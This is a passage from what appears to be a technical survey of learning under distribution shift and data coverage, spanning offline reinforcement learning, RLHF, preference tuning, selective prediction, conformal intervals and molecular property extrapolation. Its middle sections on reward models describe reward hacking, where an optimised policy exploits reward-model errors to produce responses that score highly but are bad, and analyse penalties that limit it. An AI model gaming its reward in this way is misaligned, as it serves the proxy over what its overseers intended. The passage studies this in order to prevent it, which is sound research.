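Now only the uncertainty about π matters, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the records cover well. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of guarantee the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning. The learner is not guaranteed to do better than the best well-covered policy. For instance, *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that records collected only from human drivers cover only what human drivers do.

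Coverage, like the distribution shift constant, can also be defined relative to a function class. If values are linear in some features, the records need to cover the directions in which the features vary but don't have to contain every state.

### Linear values with well-covered features

Such coverage is enough for a single decision, as it is in ordinary linear regression. If the feature vector has d entries and length at most 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of its second-moment matrix under P is 1/d, the largest value possible, then the squared error of a linear function under any Q is at most d times its squared error under P.

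With H decisions in a row, the same assumptions can be far from sufficient. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove that a learner may need on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate the value of any given policy, even when every policy's value function is linear in the features and the records have the best possible feature coverage.

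Each step of the construction has m = d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the records, and one special state that is absent from them. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features under action 1, divided by √m. The ordinary states all have the same value under action 1, so by linearity the special state's value is √m times as large. Action 1 leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step, and ordinary states give no reward before the last step. Values therefore grow by a factor of √m with each step back from the end.

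In the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of 1 or −1 with mean r. A policy that starts in the first special state then has value r·m^(H/2), which is 0 if r is 0 and 1 if r is m^(−H/2). The records for the two cases differ only in the mean of the last reward. Distinguishing a mean of m^(−H/2) from 0 takes about m^H observations, or ten billion for 20 features and 10 steps.

Wang and colleagues describe two conditions under which the method works, and one is that the distribution shifts only slightly at every step. If the second-moment matrix of the next features under the policy is at most C_h times that of the recorded features at step h, their bound on the squared error contains the product C₁C₂⋯C_H. The method works when this product is small. Over a long horizon, this requires nearly all the factors to be close to 1.

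The other is completeness (closure under Bellman updates). A Bellman update takes a function that gives values for the next step's states and calculates the values it implies one step earlier, by adding the immediate reward to the average next value. Completeness requires that updating any function in the class, even a wrong one, produces a function in the class. The learner can then fit each step by regression on its estimate for the next step, and with well-covered features each fit is accurate everywhere. Averaging over next states doesn't magnify errors, so the errors of the H regressions add up instead of multiplying. In the construction above, completeness fails because the special state's value stays √m times as large only if the next step's estimate is exactly right.

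### Concentrability with a realisable value function

The special states in that example have probability zero in the records, so the concentrability coefficient C is infinite. Chen and Jiang conjectured that a small coefficient is not enough for efficient learning, even when the class contains the true value function (realisability), and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, C is at most 16, and the class has only two functions, one of which gives the correct values for every policy. Any learner still needs on the order of S^(1/3) records to find a good policy, where S is the number of states.

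If we ignore discounting, the example begins with a choice between a safe option worth 3/8 and a risky one. The risky option leads to a random member of a hidden set of intermediate states, and no policy can reach the intermediate states outside that set.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to a reward of 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
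| Chance that an unreachable state leads to state Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |

All other outcomes give zero reward. The risky option has value 1/4 in case A and 1/2 in case B, so the right decision differs between them. But the intermediate states in the records are sampled uniformly, including unreachable ones. In both cases, an eighth of these samples lead to a reward of 1, three eighths lead to Z, and the rest lead to zero reward. The reward at Z would distinguish the cases, but it is missing from the records. Concentrability allows this omission because no policy can reach Z.

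The learner can make progress only when the same intermediate state appears more than once, for example first as a result of the risky option and then as the start of a further step. With a trillion states, such repeats are rare in any sample much smaller than a million. The problem would be trivial if the records contained only reachable states. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because the extra data on unreachable states are harmful when the learner can't tell which data are relevant.

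A bounded density ratio was enough in ordinary regression because each training label is the quantity to be predicted plus noise. In reinforcement learning, the learner must estimate long-run values from records that contain only an immediate reward and the next state. This remains difficult when the records come from actual policies. Foster and colleagues show that the number of records must then grow either as a power of S, up to logarithmic factors, or exponentially in C or in the effective horizon.

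| Coverage by the records | Assumption about values or dynamics | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| All feature directions | Linear for every policy | Exponential in the horizon |
| All feature directions | Linear and complete | Polynomial |
| Small feature shift at every step | Linear for the policy in question | Polynomial |
| Bounded concentrability | True value function in the class | Can grow with the number of states |
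| Bounded concentrability | Complete class | Polynomial |
| Bounded concentrability | True value function in the class, deterministic transitions | Polynomial |
| Bounded P(s′ given s, a)/P(s′) for every transition | True value function in the class | Polynomial |

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the horizon, the coverage constants and the complexity of the class, regardless of the number of states. The last row excludes the example because unreachable states lead to Z, which the records omit. Completeness also excludes the example, but it requires a larger function class. Applying case A's Bellman update to case B's value function gives 1/4 at reachable states and 3/4 at unreachable ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible hidden set.

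In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) combine completeness with pessimism. They consider all value functions consistent with the records, and score each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it in the starting state. Lowering the estimate for every state separately is more cautious than this, and can rule out good policies.

### Positive probability under a language model

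A language model is a policy whose state is a prompt and whose action is a response, made up of tokens (words or parts of words). Standard models give every possible next token a positive probability, so every string up to the maximum length has positive probability, and the model dominates any other policy on those strings.

This kind of domination is of little practical use, because the density ratio can still be enormous. If a new policy is certain of every token in a 100-token response and the original model gives each of them probability 1/2, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and in practice that response will never appear in samples from the original model. If the original model gives each token probability 0.99, the ratio is only about 2.7.

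### Reward models under optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the model. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions on the original responses don't guarantee good behaviour under the optimised policy, and lists optimisation's magnification of the reward model's errors among the field's most important open problems.

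If a reward model has root-mean-square error ε on a single prompt under the reference policy, and every response has probability at least p under that policy, then the model's error on any one response is at most ε/√p. The response with the highest predicted reward therefore has a true reward within 2ε/√p of the best. For a fixed reference policy, a small enough ε ensures a good result, but if p is 10⁻³⁰, ε would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵.

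For any fixed ε above zero, however, some reference policies allow a complete failure. Suppose ordinary responses have a true and predicted reward of 0.5, while one bad response has a true reward of 0, a predicted reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.001, but the policy that maximises predicted reward always gives the bad response.

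Reinforcement learning may not find that maximum, since it can reinforce the bad response only after sampling it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled outputs that score well. It finds that reward errors on outputs with low initial probability have a negligible effect. Scoring mediocre outputs too low can even speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on them.

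Best-of-N sampling explicitly limits the search to N responses drawn from the reference policy, and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. A response can't be returned unless it is drawn, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on responses from the reference policy, it is therefore at most √N·ε on the returned responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the loss of true reward grows at least in proportion to √N·ε. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but it also creates more chances for a bad response to get the highest predicted reward.

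### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the average predicted reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π_ref, which is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over responses from π. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the predicted reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the task as prediction under covariate shift with exponential weights.

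How well this works depends heavily on β. In the example with one bad response in a million, β = 0.05 raises the bad response's probability to 2%, and halving β to 0.025 raises it to 99.8%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail at any strength if the predicted reward has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are not very rare. Suppose the predicted reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, and so has a mean of 2. A new policy that raises the frequency of predicted rewards above a million to 1 in 100,000 has a mean of about 22, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.00015. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the new policy is no better than the reference policy.

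They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit. They tested the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts generated by a language model, and its scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. But they doubt that the error is independent of the true reward, and conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked. Their theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but training need not find them, and capping the reward excludes them.

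The chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²], responds much more strongly to large density ratios. In the heavy-tailed example it is about 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every policy satisfies

gain in true reward ≥ gain in predicted reward − ε√χ²,

where both gains are relative to the reference policy. A learner that maximises the right-hand side can't do worse than the reference policy, for which it is zero. In the example with one bad response, giving that response probability q raises the predicted reward by 0.5q but costs a penalty of about q, so the learner leaves the reference policy unchanged.

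*Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a similar guarantee for tasks with many steps, based on the correlation between predicted and true reward under the reference policy. In these tasks, the divergence has to compare the states and actions that policies visit. Penalising this divergence led to higher true reward in every environment tested than penalising only changes in the choice of action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work and gives a penalty proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so the policy stays closer to the reference when the reward model is less reliable.

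### Preference tuning with and without new samples

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward implied by a policy π, and adjusts π until the implied rewards fit people's comparisons. It uses only the recorded responses, while the usual method also samples new responses from the policy during training.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and online RLHF need different coverage. For DPO, the density ratio between every candidate policy and the reference policy must be bounded. This is impractical if any response might be the best one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ responses of length 53, so the reference policy gives at least one of them a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less. A candidate policy that always gives that response has a density ratio of at least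 10²⁴⁹.

Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives the third probability zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rewards implied by the DPO policy are 0.01 too low for the other two. The policy then gives each of those two 9.5% less probability than it should, and the missing probability goes to the third response, which never appears in the data. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, although the implied rewards are almost right on the data. A real reference model would give the third response a tiny positive probability, which makes the divergence finite but hardly changes the outcome.

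The usual method samples new responses, so it can measure and penalise this leak. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. The reference policy then needs to cover only the policies within this bound, and the loss is at most of order C·ε, where C is the largest density ratio among those policies and ε is again the reward model's error under the reference policy.

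C is always finite, but Song and colleagues warn that it can be exponentially large. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below 1 can give probability 5% to a response that has probability 10⁻¹⁰ under the reference. Their guarantee is useful only if they assume that this doesn't happen. Huang and colleagues therefore change one line of DPO to replace its KL penalty with one based mainly on χ². They prove that the new method needs coverage only of the policy it is compared with, if people's preferences follow a reward function.

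Song and colleagues also tested a compromise that adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on new unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, its summaries won 50.5% of GPT-4-based comparisons with the reference summaries, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence was 49, against 69 for DPO. The method still did worse than full reinforcement learning with a reward model.

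A restricted function class can again make up for missing data. In another of their examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), rewards are linear in the features, and the data compare only the first two. If people prefer the second to the first, linearity implies that the third is better still. Suppose a policy's logits are also linear in these features, and it starts with equal probabilities. Training it to make the second response e times as likely as the first gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data become less likely, which is correct if the rewards really are linear, even though it looks like a malfunction.

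### Coverage from pre-training

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so its success depends on what pre-training has made likely enough to sample. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. For a model π̂ and a distribution π of good responses,

Cov_N = the probability, for a response y drawn from π, that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N.

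Cov_N is the share of good responses to which the model assigns a probability at least N times too low. A small Cov_N is provably necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed with on the order of N samples, provided the reward distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pre-training, averages the logarithm of the same ratio (apart from a constant), but it can rank models differently from coverage. Suppose each prompt has one correct response. Model A is nearly certain of it for 99% of prompts and gives it probability e^(−1000) for the rest. Model B gives it probability e^(−8) for every prompt. B has the lower average loss, 8 compared with 10 for A, but with 1,000 attempts per prompt, A solves 99% of prompts and B solves about 28%.

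In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data distribution kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than the divergence did. The divergence also grew in proportion to response length, while coverage didn't depend on length.

Their main theorem explains why coverage can be good even when the loss is high. Whenever a model makes a training response N times too rare, its log-likelihood falls by ln N, so the model that fits the data best can't do this often. For a simple class of models with d parameters, Cov_N falls to order d/n after n training examples, up to logarithmic factors, and depends only logarithmically on response length. However, the theorem concerns the best-fitting model. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, they construct cases in which coverage gets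 worse in proportion to length, and show that normalising the gradients prevents this.

The theorem also assumes that the data distribution belongs to the model class and contains good responses to the task. If the data distribution produces a correct answer 10% of the time, a 1% coverage failure can become a 10% failure rate on the task. The theorem gives no guarantee for the task if the data distribution never produces a correct answer.

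*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests the role of coverage directly. The researchers used supervised training to make a target string more or less likely under a model, then applied reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. Success depended strongly on the string's starting probability. Models trained to avoid the string never learned to produce it, and neither did the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model. The base model almost never sampled the complete chain of reasoning, so it received almost no reward.

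Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable is still disputed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence for the second view. Trained models do better than their base models when both have a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when both have many. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work on both sides. It proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, any method may in the worst case have to check exponentially many responses before it improves significantly on the base model.

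## Choosing between wider data, stronger structure and refusing to predict

Suppose the electricity company has to plan for a summer with days of up to 45 °C, but its records stop at 30 °C. It can buy records from a hotter city, give its warmest days more weight, assume a shape for the demand curve, measure demand on the first few hot days, or decline to forecast demand on hot days.

| Option | What it assumes | What one can check, and with which data | What it costs | How it fails |
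|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider training data | The new training distribution dominates the test distribution, without huge density ratios | Coverage, with unlabelled test inputs | New labels, often where they are hardest to get | Test inputs still fall in regions the data miss |
| Reweighting | The labelling rule stays the same and P dominates Q | Extreme weights and uncovered test inputs, with unlabelled inputs from P and Q | A smaller effective sample | A few examples carry most of the weight |
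| Structural class | The true function belongs to a class whose values on the support fix its values elsewhere | Fit on the support, with training labels; fit beyond it, only with test labels | Outside knowledge, and some bias if the class is too simple | Predictions are wrong with no warning in the training data |
| A few labelled test examples | The examples are a random sample from Q | The test error itself | Labels from the test distribution | The sample is too small to learn from, or misses rare inputs |
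| Abstention | The labelling rule stays the same and the class contains the true function | The share of rejected inputs, with unlabelled test inputs | Unanswered cases, often the most important ones | The learner rejects nearly everything, or accepts wrong predictions because the class is wrong |

### What each kind of data can check

Unlabelled test inputs can reveal poor coverage. For example, a weather forecast can show that many days next summer will be hotter than any in the records, but not how demand will behave on those days. When inputs have many coordinates, a classifier that easily distinguishes test inputs from training inputs gives the same kind of warning, though one that can't distinguish them may just be too weak. Training labels can refute a structural assumption on the support, but only test labels or outside knowledge can show that it fails beyond the support.

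Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions for extrapolation into three groups. The first fixes the form of the whole function, for example as linear. The second extends a property such as monotonicity or periodicity beyond the support. The third relies on a known mechanism, such as a physical law. One of their examples is applying the results of a drug trial in adults to infants. Nobody fully understands the mechanism in that case, so any reliable conclusion about infants requires knowledge beyond the adult data.

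A good straight-line fit doesn't show whether the line still holds at 40 °C, which a company must assume when it predicts there. Checking coverage does test a central assumption behind reweighting, but it doesn't show whether the labelling rule has changed. If both the inputs and the rule may have changed in unknown ways, Lu and colleagues consider labelled validation data from the test distribution essential.

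### Larger and wider training sets

A training set can grow through more examples from the same distribution or through examples from a wider one. The two usually go together, because someone who wants ten times as many images will collect them from more sources. A test score that rises with the size of the training set therefore doesn't by itself show that wider support was the reason. Testing that requires changing either the size or the width while holding the other fixed.

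Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether wider data helps more than a larger sample, though they only come close to testing this. Henry and colleagues found that transformers often gained more from longer strings than from additional ones, which favours wider data. Adcock and colleagues found that networks improved outside the training range when given more examples from the same distribution, which favours a larger sample. Wider data probably matters most when the true function is less smooth than the ones Adcock and colleagues used.

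Larger samples can also look like wider ones, because they are less likely to miss regions that are rare under P. For example, a sample of ten million points has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing a region with a probability of one in a million. The larger sample covers more of the support of P but doesn't change the support itself.

### Declining to predict single inputs

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from known hardness results that any guarantee under arbitrary shift must either make structural assumptions or allow the learner not to commit itself on some inputs. The best-known guarantee of the second kind also needs a function class. In Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, the true function belongs to a class of VC dimension v, but P and Q can be any two distributions. The learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled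 test inputs. Its algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier h in the class that fits all the training labels.
2. Among all classifiers in the class that also fit them, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h on the remaining inputs.

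The algorithm applies the two-function argument by searching for functions that agree on the training inputs but differ on the test inputs, and it declines to predict where they differ. The true function fits the training labels, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the algorithm stops, at most a share ε of the test inputs are therefore both accepted and mislabelled by h. The algorithm never rejects a training input, because every candidate agrees with h on all of them, so it should rarely reject new inputs from P.

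With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs from Q that the learner accepts and gets wrong is at most 2ε, and the share of inputs from P that it rejects is at most ε, for

ε = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For v = 10, δ = 5% and a million examples of each kind, these shares are 6.8% and 3.4%. The square root comes from the number of rounds. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the rejection rule depends on up to 1/ε classifiers. The bound on rejections from P is therefore of order v/(nε), up to logarithmic factors. Setting this equal to ε gives ε = √(v/n). Ordinary learning without a shift achieves the faster rate v/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

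The bound limits only the share of inputs from the training distribution P that the learner rejects. No absolute limit is possible for the test distribution Q, but the share of test inputs rejected is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q. Where the density ratio is at most Λ, the learner rejects at most a share Λε of the test inputs. If training temperatures are uniform on 0–30 °C and test temperatures are uniform on 15–45 °C, the learner may reject half of the test days plus a share ε, but it makes a prediction for almost all test days below 30 °C.

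How many hot days the learner rejects depends on the function class. Suppose the company wants to predict whether demand will exceed the capacity of its power plants, and assumes this happens above some unknown temperature. If the records show demand above capacity from 22 °C upwards, every threshold that fits them gives the same answer at 40 °C, and the learner accepts all hot days. If demand has never exceeded capacity, thresholds of 31 °C and 44 °C both fit but give different answers at 40 °C, and the learner rejects every day hotter than the hottest in the records.

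In the first case, the company still relies on the threshold assumption. If factories close above 38 °C and demand falls below capacity, the learner is wrong on 23% of the test days and doesn't reject any of them. The error bound counts mistakes as a share of all test inputs, so a learner that accepts only 10% of them can meet a bound of 6.8% while getting 68% of the accepted ones wrong.

Unlabelled test inputs are essential here, because without them an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters, made 3,000 almost identical copies of it and mixed these with ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that decides when to abstain without seeing the test set, had an error of 77%. This figure presumably covers only the altered images, since half of the test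 set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet classified almost perfectly. A simple version of their own approach, which rejects whatever a second classifier recognises as test data, had a low error and rejected few ordinary letters. When the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters instead, SelectiveNet's error was only 0.8%.

The guarantees are weaker when no function in the class is perfect. If the best available function is wrong on up to 1% of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its test errors and its rejections from P both stay below 3.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using abstention as a substitute for better data. Commercial systems that classify gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A system that abstains on those faces makes fewer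 mistakes, but it serves dark-skinned people less often than others.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset, which is intractable even for very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain efficient algorithms by letting the learner reject only the test set as a whole. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

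- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has a test error of at most ε.
- Completeness: if training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could reject everything. Testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension, even in simple cases, so the learner checks only what its function class requires.

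The main test compares low-degree moments, which are averages of products such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃. If they nearly agree, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under P and Q when enough moments agree. In effect, the test checks whether the distribution shift constant of low-degree polynomials is close to 1.

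The true function is usually not a polynomial, so the theory requires two polynomials, one never above it and the other never below it, with a small average squared gap between them under P. If the moments of P and Q agree, the gap is small under Q too. The true function lies between the two polynomials at every possible input, even outside the support of P, so it must be close to both under Q.

Klivans and colleagues use a more direct test for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. The training data determine the boundary up to a small angle, and the learner counts the test inputs that lie between the possible boundaries. Learning general half-spaces from Gaussian training inputs in d dimensions takes time d^O(log(1/ε)). For convex sets, any learner of this kind needs time exponential in d, compared with only about √d for ordinary learning.

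A weakness of the definition is that the learner may reject harmless shifts. For example, if test temperatures are uniform on 15–30 °C, P dominates Q with a density ratio of at most 2, and Rejectron would reject at most a fraction 2ε of the test days. But the average temperature is 22.5 °C in the test data and 15 °C in the training data, so a moment test rejects the whole test set.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to regression. The learner compares the second-moment matrices of suitable features under P and Q. If it accepts, its root-mean-square test error is at most the lowest training error in the class plus λ + ε, where λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that a single function in the class can achieve. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (which level off for large inputs),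 the learner runs in polynomial time if the training distribution is bounded and satisfies a further technical condition.

The certificate requires no assumption about the test inputs, but the test labels must have a bounded moment of order above 2, and some such condition is provably necessary. The learner can't check this condition or estimate λ without test labels. If demand at every temperature has risen since the company made its records, but the weather hasn't changed, the learner must accept. The certificate remains formally correct because λ has grown, but the company doesn't know about the increase in λ.

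Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if P can be any distribution, rejecting whole test sets is computationally no easier than rejecting single inputs. Their proof turns a learner that rejects whole test sets into one that rejects single inputs. When the original learner rejects a test set, it has detected a difference between the training and test samples, which yields a rule that distinguishes single training inputs from test inputs slightly better than chance. The new learner uses many such rules to divide the inputs into three kinds of region. In some regions, the original learner accepts and supplies a classifier. Others contain almost only test inputs, which the new learner rejects. The rest contain almost only training inputs, so wrong predictions there hardly affect the test error.

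Because of the equivalence, known hardness results also apply to whole-set rejection. For half-spaces and arbitrary P, both tasks are at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (rules of the form "A and B, or C and D"), a problem for which researchers have sought an efficient algorithm for decades. An efficient learner therefore needs some assumption about P or more informative data. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can learn half-spaces efficiently for any P and Q if it can query the labels of inputs it chooses before receiving the test set.

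Rejecting single inputs has also become faster under assumptions on P. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) first train a classifier. They then look for a polynomial whose average over the inputs with one predicted label is much larger on the test data than on the training data, reject inputs where this polynomial is large, and repeat. For DNF formulas with s terms and uniform training inputs, this takes time d^O(log² s), compared with roughly d^√s for earlier methods.

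If the learner may reject a share η of inputs from P, their bound on the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong is

λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error in the class)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ. Suppose one function is best on both counts, is wrong on 0.1% of training examples and is always right in the test. With η = 5%, the bound is 4% plus ε. With η = 1%, it is 20% plus ε.

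### Prediction intervals

A learner can report an interval instead of refusing to predict. Conformal prediction makes such intervals valid for any predictor f. The user sets aside n labelled examples, computes the errors |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, and takes r to be the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 errors, so the interval f(x) ± r contains its label with probability at least 90%.

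Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. If the n + 1 examples are shuffled and example i is the test example, the probability density of the list is the product of all the training densities times w(xᵢ), where w is the ratio of test density to training density. Given the shuffled list, example i is therefore the test example with probability w(xᵢ)/Σw. To restore the 90% guarantee, the user has to weight each error by this probability when choosing r and treat the new example's unknown error as infinite.

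The method makes no assumption about the true function, but it needs w. If w is infinite at the new input, or if w(x) makes up more than 10% of the total weight, the interval is infinite, which amounts to abstaining. For P = N(0, 1), Q = N(3, 1) and 1,000 held-out examples, the interval is infinite for about half of the test inputs, even though P dominates Q.

Without the weights, coverage can fall far below the nominal level. In the example with test temperatures of 15–45 °C, suppose all the misses of a 90% interval under P occur between 15 and 30 °C. Coverage is then 80% on those days and possibly zero on hotter ones, so only 40% of test days are certain to be covered. If the weights use an estimated ratio ŵ that averages 1 under P, the guarantee holds for the test distribution that ŵ defines, and coverage under Q can be lower by up to half the average of |ŵ − w| under P.

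### What test labels buy

Test labels can reveal a failure that no amount of unlabelled data can. If a classifier is right on all 59 randomly chosen test inputs, the user can rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out 1% or more takes 299 inputs, again with no errors. These numbers don't depend on P, the function class or the size of the network. But the user has to choose the inputs at random from Q after training, and a small sample gives little information about rare inputs.

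Learning from test labels takes more of them. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the best possible rate for a class of VC dimension v and transfer exponent ρ, when the learner has n_P labelled training examples and n_Q labelled test examples. If the label noise is equally severe in both, the excess test error is of order

min{ (v/n_P)^(1/((2 − β)ρ)), (v/n_Q)^(1/(2 − β)) },

where a larger β again means milder noise. The minimum means that, up to constant factors, the learner loses nothing by ignoring one of the two samples. For v = 10, ρ = 2 and a million training examples, the two terms are equal at about 3,200 test labels. With 300 test labels the learner should rely on the training set, and with 30,000 it could discard it.

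In practice ρ is unknown, so it isn't clear which sample to ignore. Training one classifier on each sample and comparing them on held-out test labels adds an error of order 1/√n_Q. With 300 labels this is about 6%, while the training set alone could achieve an error of about 0.3% if the noise is mild. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this added error by keeping only the classifiers whose training error is close to the lowest, then choosing the one that does best on the test labels.

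For smooth functions, *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* finds a similar pattern. Except in one regime, where the two samples reinforce each other, the rate is that of the better of two estimators, each trained on one sample. Kpotufe and Martinet show that in classification, test labels can improve results dramatically or hardly at all, depending on how thinly the training inputs cover the neighbourhoods of test inputs. Their procedure requests test labels only when they help.

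### Molecules outside the measured range

Chemists often look for materials with more extreme properties than any they have measured. Takashige, Suzumura and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?*, tested this kind of extrapolation with Graphormer, a transformer that takes a molecule's structure as input. They used labels from a large public dataset to train it to predict the energy gap between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied orbitals. The mean absolute error was 0.091 when test molecules had gaps within the training range, and 0.692, more than seven times as large, when all of them had larger gaps than any in training. The predictions hardly ever exceeded a certain value, and the error on molecules outside the range was lowest within the first ten of 80 passes through the training data.

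The training and test molecules are split by gap, which is a label rather than an input. But if a molecule's structure determines its gap, no molecule can belong to both groups, so the training and test distributions are mutually singular. Reweighting can't help, because the density ratio is zero on every training molecule. Conformal intervals based on errors within the training range would be far too narrow, and correctly weighted ones would be infinitely wide.

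Refusing to predict would avoid most of the errors if the large-gap molecules look different enough from the rest, but it would also discard the molecules the chemist wants to find. A structural assumption would have to come from chemistry, for instance that certain groups of atoms contribute fixed amounts to the gap. Graphormer's good fit within the range is not evidence for any such assumption. More labels can come from simulation, which can calculate the gap of any given molecule. A few dozen simulations of large-gap molecules would probably be enough to expose an error of 0.69, but the chemist uses the model to avoid running simulations.

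Takashige and colleagues also pretrained the model on tasks that need only structures, such as guessing a hidden atom. This slightly improved the ranking of large-gap molecules, and including the structures of the test molecules helped, but the predicted values were still inaccurate. A chemist could use such a ranking to decide which molecules to simulate next, and add the results to the training set.
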